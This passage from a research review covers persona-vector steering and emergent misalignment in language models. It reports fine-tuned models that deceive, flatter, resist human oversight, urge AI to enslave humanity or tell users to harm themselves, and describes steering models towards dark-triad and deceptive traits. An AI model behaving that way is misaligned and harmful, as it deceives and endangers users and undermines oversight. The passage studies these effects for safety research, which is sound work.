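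Most of the individual correlations from GPT-4o were close to −1 or 1, while the human correlations ranged from −0.65 to 0.76. Ma and Powell conclude that the model overestimates how strongly attitudes are connected. It may, but their method would give extreme values even for a perfect forecaster. Suppose two opinions correlate at 0.3. The best guess for somebody one standard deviation above average on the first opinion is 0.3 standard deviations above average on the second, and for somebody two above, it is 0.6. These guesses rise in a straight line, so before rounding they correlate perfectly with the answers in the prompt. The slope of that line would be a better measure of exaggeration.

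Prediction of this kind blurs the difference between static and dynamic constraint. When researchers change the belief in the prompt, the model infers a different sort of person and changes its other answers to match. Those changes reflect the model's estimate of how beliefs correlate across people, though they look like spillover from one belief to another. Coppock and Green's elite sample suggests that correlation and spillover can differ. A good forecaster who learned that a member of that elite was one standard deviation more libertarian on taxes would guess that the member was 0.22 standard deviations more libertarian on veterans' healthcare, yet persuading real members on one subject barely moved their opinions on others.

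The models' knowledge is also partly stereotype. When Corso and colleagues added personal details to the prompt, the models gave more conspiracist answers for Republicans, poorer people and people who were not white, roughly in line with some surveys. But they also gave more conspiracist answers for older people, whereas researchers have mostly found either no effect of age or more conspiracism among the young. In the 2019 survey by Uscinski and colleagues, anti-establishment orientation fell with age. The models may have learned the popular image of older people sharing false stories online.

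It may make little difference to a chatbot's users whether conspiracy beliefs cluster in the model's own answers or the model can only reproduce that clustering when it plays a character. In either case, if a developer lists some conspiracy beliefs in a system prompt, the resulting character will probably hold many others. The difference matters more when nobody has asked the model to play a character, because being able to predict a conspiracy theorist's answers need not affect the answers a model gives as itself.

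## What else changes when a trait is steered inside a model?

Steering one trait usually changes others too, but much less. Some, but not all, of these side effects resemble the way traits go together in people. Most of the evidence concerns personality and antisocial traits. Researchers have also steered a model towards the persona of a conspiracy theorist, but a university account of that work mentions no measurements of the model's other attitudes.

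Steering reduces one weakness of prompting experiments. Nobody tells the model whom to imagine while it answers, so its answers are less likely to be predictions of what someone else would say. Some of the weakness remains because researchers usually find the steering direction by first having the model play a role.

### Making a persona vector

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, used Anthropic's method to make ten vectors for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with one for each end of the five broad personality traits, such as "nervous" and "calm" for neuroticism. To make the "careless" vector, they gave a description of the trait to a stronger language model, which wrote forty questions and five pairs of instructions. One in each pair told Qwen to be careless, and the other told it not to be. The researchers recorded Qwen's activations while it answered half of the questions under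 both kinds of instruction, and kept the other half for testing.

A model processes text in a series of layers, and its activation at each layer, h, is a list of thousands of numbers. The researchers averaged h over the length of each answer, and then over all the answers with the trait and all the answers without it. The persona vector, v, is the difference:

v = average h with the trait − average h without the trait

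Suppose that h had only two numbers, and that they averaged (7, 5) in careless answers and (4, 1) in the others. The vector would be (3, 4). To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of this vector at a chosen layer while the model writes:

new h = h + α × v

The researcher sets the strength, α. If α is 2, an activation of (4, 1) becomes (10, 9). A negative α pushes the model away from the trait.

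The effect of steering depends a good deal on the layer. Feng and colleagues used an LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's answers) to rate each trait from 0 to 100. Without steering, the ten traits averaged 49. Steering at layer 20 with a strength of 1 raised the average to 71, but steering at the other four layers they tried never raised it above 57. The judge seems reliable, since its ratings of 200 answers correlated at about 0.91 with those of three human experts.

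Both sets of answers follow an instruction, so the effects of playing a part should largely cancel out in the subtraction. But careless answers are further from how Qwen normally writes, and that difference stays in the vector along with carelessness.

Anthropic's announcement of the method reports each vector's effect on its own trait but not on the others. Its evidence of spillover comes from fine-tuning on wrong answers to math questions, whereas Feng and colleagues measured spillover from steering itself.

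### Nervous but not very careless

The cosine between two vectors measures how closely their directions agree. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. We calculate it by multiplying the vectors number by number, adding up the results and dividing that sum by the product of the two lengths. If the "nervous" vector were (5, 0) and the "careless" vector (3, 4), the sum would be 15 + 0 = 15. Both vectors have a length of 5, so the cosine would be 15 / 25 = 0.6. Adding the "nervous" vector would move the activation 5 units in the "nervous" direction and 3 units in the "careless" direction.

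Feng and colleagues found a cosine of 0.60 for the real vectors. A cosine is calculated without comparing individuals or changing anything, so it measures neither static nor dynamic constraint, even though it looks like a correlation between two traits.

The researchers measured dynamic constraint by steering Qwen with the "nervous" vector alone. At a strength of 2, the nervousness score rose from 13.0 to 96.8 and the carelessness score from 2.8 to 18.2. The spillover into carelessness was 15.4 points, or 18 per cent of the rise in nervousness.

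That is much less than we would expect from a cosine of 0.6. If the two vectors are about equally long, the "nervous" vector at a strength of 2 moves the activation in the "careless" direction by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 times the length of the "careless" vector. The "careless" vector itself raised carelessness by 81 points at a strength of only 1. So the part the two vectors share is probably not what makes an answer careless.

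Feng and colleagues attribute such overlaps to stereotypes in the training text. The cosine was 0.75 between "calm" and "dependable" and 0.64 between "outgoing" and "careless". The vectors may also overlap because they share a shift away from the model's usual manner. Without steering, Qwen scored above 90 for calmness and dependability and below 15 for nervousness and carelessness. Steering it towards nervousness or carelessness therefore moves it away from the default assistant. Other researchers have found a direction for this default assistant, called the Assistant Axis.

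Other pairs of traits showed little spillover. The "inventive" vector raised inventiveness by 25.1 points and carelessness by 0.7, and did not raise nervousness. In another test, the researchers kept the strength of the "outgoing" vector at 1 and varied the "compassionate" vector from −1 to 2. Agreeableness rose by 13.1 points and extraversion by 1.9. They take this as evidence that the two traits are independent, although extraversion rose 15 per cent as much as agreeableness, close to the 18 per cent ratio for nervousness and carelessness. Agreeableness was already near the top of its scale and had little room to rise, which inflates the 15 per cent figure.

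Small side effects can add up when vectors are combined. Adding the "inventive" and "nervous" vectors together raised carelessness by 8.4 points, the sum of the 0.7 and 7.7 points they produced separately at the same strength. The researchers checked only this combination in this way.

The 18 per cent spillover happens to equal the one in the 2024 experiment that used a chatbot to reduce conspiracy beliefs, but we shouldn't read much into this. The scales are different, and Feng and colleagues chose this pair of traits for their overlapping vectors.

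Some traits barely respond even to their own vectors. The "self-interested" vector raised self-interest from 7.7 to only 20.8 at a strength of 2, and Feng and colleagues attribute this small increase to safety training. This would complicate any comparison with the human link between conspiracism and antisocial traits. If steering Qwen toward conspiracism didn't make it more selfish, the reason might be that selfishness is hard to induce in Qwen.

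### Other ways of finding a direction

The cosine between two traits' directions also depends on how researchers find those directions. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) asked Llama 3.3 70B to answer a personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters. They then gave the model each character's self-description, had it respond to ten ordinary requests and recorded its activations. For each trait, they used linear regression to find the direction in the activations that best predicted the characters' questionnaire scores.

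The resulting directions for the five traits were nearly at right angles. This wouldn't necessarily contradict the overlaps in *PERSONA* even if the models were the same. A difference between averages retains everything that separates careless answers from careful ones, including nervousness if the careless answers also tend to be nervous. A regression can give nervousness less weight if it also varies for other reasons. So a small cosine is weak evidence that two traits are unconnected in a model, and a large one is weak evidence that steering one will change the other.

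Frising and Balcells found that their directions were better for detecting personality than for changing it. When Llama had to choose five of ten statements about itself, steering could switch its choices from introverted to extraverted ones. But steering made no difference to these choices if the prompt already described an extraverted character, and they saw little effect in open-ended answers. One likely reason is that they changed the activations only at the last word of the prompt. Changing them throughout the answer seems to work better.

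### A partial match with human personality

In people, the five broad personality traits form two looser groups. Conscientiousness, agreeableness and low neuroticism tend to occur together, a combination psychologists call stability. Extraversion and openness also tend to occur together, and this pair is called plasticity. In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) tested whether steering would reproduce these two "metatraits" in 13 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

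The researchers made each vector from 1,000 short first-person statements, half expressing the trait and half its opposite. They then steered each model towards and away from each trait at ten strengths, from zero to the strongest that had worked well. At every strength, the model described what it would do in a series of situations, and they scored its answers for all five traits. For example, if agreeableness rose steadily as they increased conscientiousness, the two traits were positively correlated across the ten strengths.

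The two metatraits predict the sign of the correlation for four pairs of traits.

| Pair of traits | Predicted relationship | Models that matched, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | Positive | 10 |
| Neuroticism and agreeableness | Negative | 9 |
| Extraversion and openness | Positive | 4 |
| Neuroticism and conscientiousness | Negative | 1 |

In total, the models matched in 24 of 52 cases (46 per cent), and none matched on all four pairs. Blas and colleagues suggest that the models may represent personality differently from people.

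The 46 per cent match rate is better than chance. A case counted as a match only if the correlation had the right sign whichever of the two traits the researchers steered, and in either direction. If the signs of these four correlations were random, one case in sixteen would match. If steering towards and away from a trait always gave the same sign, one in four would. A few of the 52 cases also counted as failures because they had no usable data. The models therefore reproduce part of the human pattern, mainly the links with agreeableness.

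The results for neuroticism and conscientiousness are hard to reconcile with *PERSONA*, where steering Qwen towards nervousness made it somewhat more careless. The two studies used different models and tests. In this part of their work, Blas and colleagues scored answers with simple classifiers trained on the same statements used to make the vectors. The classifiers were not given the situation the model was responding to, so they may have measured style more than substance.

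Even with perfect measurements, a mismatch between steering results and the metatraits would not show that models differ from people. The metatraits describe which traits tend to occur together across people (static constraint), whereas steering measures how changing one trait changes others (dynamic constraint).

Blas and colleagues also report a measure of "leakage", which was 0.4 for one Qwen model and 0.7 for another. Their formula averages correlations, although they describe the result as how far the other traits move per unit of steering. If the target trait rises from 1 to 5 and another from 3.0 to 3.1, both in even steps, the correlation is 1 even though the second trait has hardly changed. Blas and colleagues also left out trends that were far from linear, which tends to raise the correlations. We therefore can't compare their leakage with the spillover of 18 per cent in *PERSONA*.

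### Adding two vectors at once

If two traits belong to one cluster, it should be easy to increase both at once. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested all 171 pairs of 19 general traits, including evil, sycophancy, sarcasm and optimism, in Qwen3-8B. For each pair, they added both vectors at full strength and compared each trait's score with its score when steered alone.

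Three of the 19 traits counted as natural, meaning the model already shows them without steering. The other 16 counted as steerable, meaning the model shows them much more when steered.

| Pair | Both traits appear | One trait dominates | Both traits fall sharply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural and one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable traits | 35 | 45 | 40 |

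In 40 pairs, all made up of two steerable traits, both traits fell by more than 20 points. Interference with only one trait was more widespread. In 22 of the 48 pairs that combined a natural trait with a steerable one, the steerable trait was suppressed while the natural one persisted. This makes sense if a vector for a natural trait mostly pushes the model towards how it already behaves.

Sixteen traits that interfere this often are unlikely to depend on a single factor, such as a general readiness to misbehave. But the experiment steered the model at twice the usual strength, and some of the interference may come from steering too strongly in any direction. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this with random vectors of the same length. The result for natural traits also covers less than it appears to, because each of the 51 pairs behind it includes at least one of the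 same three traits.

Interference also differs from spillover, because two traits might suppress each other when a researcher steers both, even if steering either one alone leaves the other unchanged.

### Exploitation, empathy and deception

In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) steered a model towards the dark triad (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy), which correlates weakly with anti-establishment attitudes in people. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, each tending to respond to one recognisable idea. Increasing a feature's activation works much like adding a persona vector, but features are narrower.

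To choose the features, Berg and Lulla had Llama 3.3 70B respond to 140 questionnaire statements both as a manipulative person and as a kind one. The three features that best distinguished the manipulative responses were labeled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences". They amplified all three and gave the model a set of tests, five times each. For comparison, they also prompted the unsteered model to be deeply Machiavellian. All scores below are on scales from 1 to 5.

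| Measure | No steering | Steered | Machiavellian prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark triad questionnaire | 2.56 | 3.31 | 4.66 |
| Antisocial choices in 12 new situations | 1.38 | 2.15 | 4.83 |
| Callousness | 1.77 | 3.73 | 5.00 |
| Enjoying others' suffering | 1.25 | 2.33 | 4.42 |
| Caring about others | 5.00 | 4.00 | 1.83 |
| Recognising others' emotions | 3.92 | 3.50 | 4.27 |

The steered model was more willing to exploit a colleague's mistake (2.0 to 4.0) and to take credit for a team's work (2.0 to 4.0). It also became much more callous, but its self-reported ability to recognise emotions, known as cognitive empathy, fell by only 0.42 points, about a fifth as much as callousness rose. People with strong dark triad traits similarly tend to understand other people's feelings without sharing them. Berg and Lulla describe cognitive empathy as intact, which slightly overstates the result given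 this drop. Steering in the opposite direction raised cognitive empathy to 4.42.

The score for antisocial choices changed by 0.77 points on a five-point scale, a reported effect size of 10.6 standard deviations. In a study of people, an effect size of 0.5 is respectable. This one is so large mainly because one model gives nearly the same answers every time, which makes the standard deviation tiny.

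Berg and Lulla's most surprising claim is that deception is separate from other antisocial behaviour. Part of their evidence comes from a game in which the model sends advice to a trusting partner and can gain by lying. Steering did not change its answers, but neither did the Machiavellian prompt, so the game may be insensitive to changes in deceptiveness. When the model explained its choices, it sometimes wrote that it would gain from options that paid it the same amount.

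Two of the 12 new situations give better evidence. In one, the model could let a colleague take the blame for something, and in the other, it could hide a defect in a car it was selling. Steering left both scores at 1.0, the lowest possible. These questions can detect a change, because the 12 scores averaged 4.83 under the Machiavellian prompt, for a total of 58. Even if the other ten were all 5, these two must have averaged at least 4.

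Two questions are still weak evidence for the claim, which also depends on what counts as deception. Steering made the model more willing to let a misunderstanding continue when it stood to gain (2.0 to 3.6), which Berg and Lulla classify as exploitation. It also made the model willing to hide a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. A safer conclusion is that steering increased some kinds of dishonesty but not others.

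The features also had somewhat different effects when amplified alone. "Acting without consequences" increased aggression and callousness, while "manipulation and control" mainly increased exploitation. On average, the features did not reinforce one another. Amplifying all three had an effect of 0.77 on antisocial choices, slightly less than the 0.85 total of their separate effects (0.19, 0.34 and 0.32). Berg and Lulla argue that the features do reinforce one another, because amplifying all three had a larger effect than amplifying any one. A few behaviours did appear only when all three were active.

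### Side effects of steering itself

Some of the changes seen when researchers steer a trait have other causes. When Berg and Lulla reversed the direction of steering, Machiavellianism and psychopathy fell as expected, but narcissism rose. The model also endorsed harm in 40 per cent of moral dilemmas where harm did little good and 36 per cent of those where it did more good, compared with 20 per cent of each without steering. In the original direction, the figures were 48 and 50 per cent. Since steering in either direction made the model endorse harm more often, much of the increase probably comes from disturbing the model rather than from the trait.

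This affects another of their conclusions. They repeated the experiment with three features chosen for their labels, such as "narcissistic", and found that the model's dark triad questionnaire scores rose while its choices in the 12 new situations did not become more antisocial. They concluded that such features change only how a model describes itself. But these features also raised the model's endorsement of harm in the dilemmas, to 46 and 56 per cent. Either the features did change its choices, or almost any disturbance changes its answers to the dilemmas. In both cases, a questionnaire alone is a poor way to find out what steering has done.

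Steering a trait can also change a model's abilities. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered open models towards the high and low ends of each of the five broad traits by adjusting individual neurons. Across four models of similar size, all ten personas raised average scores on a test of following instructions, by 11 to 15 percentage points. All ten lowered scores on a test of reasoning, in one case by almost 40 points. Since opposite personas moved scores in the same direction, the cause is more likely to be the adjustment of the neurons than personality.

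Comparing the high and low ends of a trait removes some of this disturbance. In 14 of 19 such comparisons, Chen and colleagues found a difference in the direction expected from research on people. For example, models usually did better on the tests when steered towards high openness than towards low openness. If the comparisons were independent, 14 or more would match by chance about 3 per cent of the time, but they aren't independent because they share models and tests.

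Anthropic found a similar drawback when it tried to undo the effects of bad training data. Subtracting the unwanted persona vector after fine-tuning removed the trait but made the model less capable. Adding the vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards worked better, with little or no loss of ability. Anthropic compares this to a vaccine. Because the vector already supplies the trait, the model can fit the training data without changing its own weights in that direction.

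### Steering towards a conspiracy theorist

A team from MIT and the University of California San Diego has applied a related method to conspiracism. In *Aggregate and conquer*, an early version of the work, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) start with prompts labelled by whether they belong to a concept, and train a predictor at each layer to infer the label from the model's activations. They then find the direction in which small changes to the activations alter the prediction most, averaged over the prompts, and use it as the concept vector for that layer.

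Beaglehole and colleagues steer the model by adding a multiple of each layer's vector at that layer. As few as 64 labelled prompts can be enough. In the early version, they steered models towards concepts such as Shakespearean English and dishonesty, and combinations of them.

The later version, published in *Science*, covers 512 concepts, including fears, moods and personas. Its abstract, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Ghost in the Machine*, reports that larger models were easier to steer and that concept vectors worked across languages. According to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*, the team found a "conspiracy theorist" vector in a large model that handles both images and text by comparing the model's activations on 100 prompts about conspiracies with those on 100 other prompts. After they strengthened the concept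 and asked about the origins of the "Blue Marble", a photograph of the Earth taken from Apollo 17, the model answered in the tone of a conspiracy theorist.

MIT News mentions no measurement of the model's attitudes after steering. We can't infer from one answer about a space photograph whether the steered model would also suspect a plot behind a vaccine or an election, let alone whether it would be more populist. The Apollo missions are also a favourite subject of conspiracy theorists, so the question itself may have helped produce the conspiratorial tone.

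People who debunk conspiracy theories write about them as often as believers do, so if the 100 prompts differed from the rest mainly in subject, the vector may contain the topic of conspiracies as well as a readiness to believe in them. Anthropic's method could separate the two more cleanly by comparing suspicious and trusting answers to the same questions, which would also have to be politically balanced.

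The other steering experiments concerned personality, antisocial behaviour, style or ability. None tested whether making a model more conspiracist also makes it more populist, more inclined to see politics as a fight between good and evil, or more left-wing or right-wing. Such a study would need to steer in both directions and compare the results with the effects of random vectors of the same length, because disturbing a model may change its answers for reasons unrelated to conspiracism. It could also include a personality test. In people, the five broad personality traits have almost no correlation with conspiracism, so a conspiracist vector that greatly changed a model's extraversion or conscientiousness would probably represent something besides conspiracism.

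## Does training on one harmful behaviour change a model's other traits?

It often does. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code or give bad advice about cars may go on to recommend crimes, insult people or call for machines to rule humanity. Researchers call this spread from narrow harmful training to broadly harmful behaviour emergent misalignment. It also appeared in Anthropic's experiment with wrong answers to mathematics questions. The traits that change together are mostly antisocial, and the main tests don't cover suspicion of elites.

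### Six thousand examples of insecure code

Betley, Warncke and colleagues discovered the effect and described it in a preprint in February 2025 and in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw. According to the *Peer Review File* published with the *Nature* article, they removed comments and explicit mentions of security, so the examples look like ordinary programming help.

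Nature Asia reports that the original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned model did so more than 80 per cent of the time. The fine-tuned model also gave harmful answers to about 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original gave none. For example, it wrote that AI should enslave humanity and told users to electrocute themselves.

The 20 per cent figure comes from eight questions that the researchers selected. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that they found a rate of only 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. The spillover was therefore roughly a quarter of the rise in insecure code on the selected questions, and 7 or 8 per cent of it on the others.

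### When the user asks for the flaw

In the most important control, the assistant's code was the same, but the user had asked for insecure code, for instance for a computer security class. Models fine-tuned on these examples rarely gave harmful answers. Flawed code alone is therefore not enough to produce the effect, and it also matters whether the user asked for it.

*Nature*'s referees disagreed about why the control removes the effect. One thought that fine-tuning in effect strengthens whatever motives would explain an answer. Another suggested that mentioning a security class gives the model a harmless context for the flaws, so it learns to write insecure code for such classes and nothing spreads to other questions. Betley and colleagues replied that later studies had produced the effect with bad medical and legal advice. This shows that the effect doesn't depend on code, but it doesn't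 settle why the control removes it.

The control result has also failed to replicate in a smaller model. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on both datasets and found harmful answers in 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of cases after ordinary insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after the educational version. These rates are so low that the comparison is a weak test, but a more sensitive measure showed a small difference in the expected direction. The first step of training on insecure code pushed the model towards harmful answers about 7 per cent harder than the first step on the educational version.

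The second referee also suspected that narrow training had only stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. Betley and colleagues had compared their model with one trained to comply with such requests, and the two behaved very differently. Many of the harmful answers were replies to innocent questions, where there was nothing to refuse. Training on lists of numbers with sinister associations also produced the effect, but training on numbers that GPT-4o generated with a benign instruction or no instruction did not.

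### One feature out of two million

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They first showed that the effect also occurs outside code, using sets of 6,000 questions they wrote about health, law, education, careers, personal finance, cars, mathematics and science, with correct and incorrect answers to each question. Fine-tuning on incorrect answers in any of these subjects made the model broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on correct answers did not. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones.

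They then used a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Berg and Lulla used to steer a model towards the dark triad. It approximates each activation as a sum:

activation ≈ f₁ × d₁ + f₂ × d₂ + f₃ × d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction that belongs to one feature, and each f is the strength of that feature for a given word. OpenAI's autoencoder had 2.1 million features but learned to use only a few at a time, so nearly every f is zero. Researchers can therefore work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

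The researchers measured each feature's average activity while the models answered 44 test questions, and calculated how much it rose after fine-tuning. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of 1,000 features whose activity had risen, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

The most powerful feature in OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) was one called the "toxic persona". Texts that activate it include the recorded boasts of a Nazi war criminal and the schemes of a fictional villain. When the researchers increased the feature's activity in the original GPT-4o, the model gave harmful answers in the style of a comically evil character. When they reduced it in the fine-tuned models, harmful answers became rarer, and almost vanished in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice. The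 change in this feature's activity also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one.

The toxic persona feature looks like a latent factor that researchers can observe and change directly, but several overlapping factors would fit the results better than one. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice. Raising the toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, whereas raising a satire feature caused factual errors. Wang and colleagues found that no single feature reproduced the mixture of bad behaviours in any fine-tuned model.

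A small amount of further training mostly reversed the change. Training the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated its harmful answers, and a similar amount of correct health advice cut the rate to 0.5 per cent. On a broader set of tests, however, some bad behaviours did not fully return to their original level.

### A lesson that is hard to keep narrow

Insecure code is an inconvenient training set for studying emergent misalignment in open models. In the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, it has produced the effect only in versions specialised for programming, according to *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026). Turner, Soligo and colleagues therefore created "model organisms", small models that show the effect clearly. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned open models on bad medical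 advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Up to 40 per cent of answers to unrelated questions were harmful, and nearly all answers still made sense. The effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters. The team also produced it with a rank-1 adapter, which alters a single weight matrix along a single direction.

A model trained on bad medical advice can also learn to give harmful answers on other subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports an argument by Soligo and colleagues (2026) that general misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. One plausible reason is that the training examples contain only medical questions, so training never penalises harmful answers about anything else. The rule "give harmful answers" fits the examples as well as "give harmful answers about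 medicine", and the model doesn't have to learn when to stop. Wang and colleagues add that a model has probably learned to represent malicious characters from its original training text, and strengthening one of these is a quick way to fit the new examples.

Two attempts to force a narrower result support this argument. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules but found no convincing case in which a model fitted the training data equally well and behaved better elsewhere. Nadaf had a model read identical text, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one, to identify a small set of directions, then blocked them throughout fine-tuning. Blocking random directions made no difference to the rate of harmful answers. Blocking the identified ones cut it from 27.7 per cent to zero, but the model also failed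 to learn the narrow bad behaviour.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models master the target task before they become broadly misaligned, and that stopping training early usually prevents the broader misalignment while keeping over 90 per cent of task performance. If so, a model can learn the task without its other traits changing, though continued training tends to change them.

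### Which traits change

Most early studies reported a single rate of harmful answers, which doesn't identify the traits involved. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight behaviours separately, using 3,202 test questions. They fine-tuned each of eight open models separately on thirteen harmful datasets, producing 104 models. They also trained controls on harmless answers, nearly always to the same prompts. Two LLM judges scored the answers.

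For each behaviour, they calculated how much of the remaining room to get worse the model had used up:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model that goes from 20 to 40 per cent bad answers has a shift of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means every answer is bad.

| Behaviour | Shift after harmful training | Shift in controls |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.43 | −0.11 |
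| Hallucination | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Discrimination | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Hostility to human oversight | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Abusive language | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Dangerous content | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| Sycophancy | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | 0.04 | −0.02 |

The figure for deception overstates the change, because the original models already deceived in 40 to 70 per cent of cases. In Gemma 4 31B, for example, a rise of only 12 percentage points counts as a shift of 0.43.

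Two of the datasets targeted a behaviour that the benchmark also measures, so we can estimate spillover. Averaged over the eight models, training on made-up facts shifted hallucination by 0.61 and five other behaviours by 0.31, a spillover of about 50 per cent. Training on flattery shifted sycophancy by 0.38 and the other behaviours by 0.33, a spillover of 87 per cent. These estimates are rough because only 23 hallucination questions and 71 sycophancy questions remained after the researchers excluded subjects that appeared in the training data. Still, both are far above the 18 per cent that Feng and colleagues found when they steered a model towards nervousness.

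The eight behaviours tended to change together. One component explained 77.5 per cent of the variance in their shifts, about twice the 38 per cent that one factor explained in Goertzel's survey of conspiracy beliefs. But the calculation compares different models trained on the same data. Ministral 3 14B changed a great deal on most behaviours (an average shift of 0.57) and Qwen3.8 27B hardly changed (0.001). That difference is enough to make all eight behaviours correlate. The component may therefore largely measure how susceptible a model is to this kind of fine-tuning, so it isn't good evidence that one trait inside a model drives the others.

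Deception was partly separate from the other traits and dominated a second component, which accounted for 9.8 per cent of the variance. This gives some support to Berg and Lulla's argument, based on their steering experiment, that deception is distinct from other antisocial behaviour. The support is weak because the judges' deception scores agreed poorly with a human rater's (0.44 and 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and noisy scores could also make deception look separate by lowering its correlations with other traits.

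### How far does it really spread?

Critics have reason to think the effect is narrower than its name suggests. After the harmful training, most of a model's answers usually stay normal, and some models barely change. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. In its experiments, the length of the example answers largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once. Answer length might also explain other quick cures, including OpenAI's.

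Some of the apparent spread also stays within the subject of the training data. One of the eight original questions asks how to make a quick buck, and a model trained on risky financial advice can give a harmful answer to that without having generalised. Turner and colleagues found that 90 per cent of their sports model's harmful answers were not about sport, but most of those answers, like the training examples, were responses to people seeking advice.

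Li and colleagues tested this objection. They measured how far each of 822 prompts from real conversations lay from the centre of the training data in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, the model's answers were more harmful for prompts closer to the centre, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. This probably overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of any one answer, because they averaged scores over groups of prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. They also rewrote the same content in different formats, and the code version produced only about half as much misalignment as the advice version.

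They found the same divide inside the models. The misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were almost at right angles (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. When they prompted a model to play an evil character, rather than fine-tuning it, its answers were no less harmful on distant subjects. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't seem to replace the whole character at once. The change it causes is smaller on more distant subjects. Similarly, Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt found that people's other attitudes changed more if they were closer to the targeted one.

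Domingues and colleagues' benchmark, published three months later, addresses part of this criticism. They excluded test questions on the same subject as the training data and still found broad changes, while harmless training on the same prompts had almost no effect. They also found changes that the original eight questions did not detect. Models trained on insecure code gave no harmful answers to those questions on average, yet their shift on tests of discrimination was 0.18. That dataset lacked a closely matched control, so part of this shift could come from training on code of any kind. The researchers did not exclude questions by format, so Li and colleagues' point about format still applies.

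Newer models may be less vulnerable, since the two most recent in the benchmark, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B, changed least. But Domingues and colleagues suspect that Qwen's result is due to their fine-tuning method, which did not modify some components in 48 of the model's 64 layers.

### Hostile to people, but to elites?

The resulting cluster of traits has much in common with the dark triad. The affected models manipulate and demean people, recommend crimes, endanger users and make some extreme political statements, such as praising dictators.

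The benchmark's eight behaviours don't include conspiracism or distrust of institutions. The closest test is TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, including some about conspiracy theories. Performance on it worsened by 0.30, but Domingues and colleagues count it as a test of hallucination and don't report the conspiracy questions separately. A model that had only become less accurate would also do worse on it. Another part of the benchmark measures whether models will help write disinformation when asked, not what they would assert unprompted.

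OpenAI's 44 questions cover health, unethical and dangerous activities, power, vulnerable users, and opinions, including the model's political beliefs. A model could express conspiracist beliefs when asked about politics. But Wang and colleagues defined misalignment as malicious intent to harm or control humans, or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. An answer claiming that a secret group runs the government would not count as misaligned on that basis alone. These tests could therefore have missed a large rise in conspiracism.

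The hostility they did detect is not populist, since answers calling for AI to enslave humanity target ordinary people as well as elites. The benchmark's questions about human oversight cover whether AI should be free of human control, not whether governments or experts deceive the public, so they don't measure resentment of authority. Praise for dictators is closer to right-wing authoritarianism, which is only weakly correlated with conspiracist belief in people.

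Antisocial traits and anti-establishment views are only weakly linked in people, so emergent misalignment could leave conspiracism almost unchanged and still match the human pattern. A large rise in conspiracism would depart from that pattern.

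## Does training on one opinion bring the rest of an ideology?

Training on one opinion usually brings part of the ideology. Models fine-tuned on answers that lean left or right on one topic tend to lean the same way on others, even if the training answers are reasonable and never mention a party. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, call this ideological generalisation. Unlike emergent misalignment, it doesn't require harmful training examples. Most of their models moved left or right, not in the anti-establishment direction that goes with conspiracism in people. The closest to an anti-establishment shift was in a model trained on false claims about food.

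### One political topic at a time

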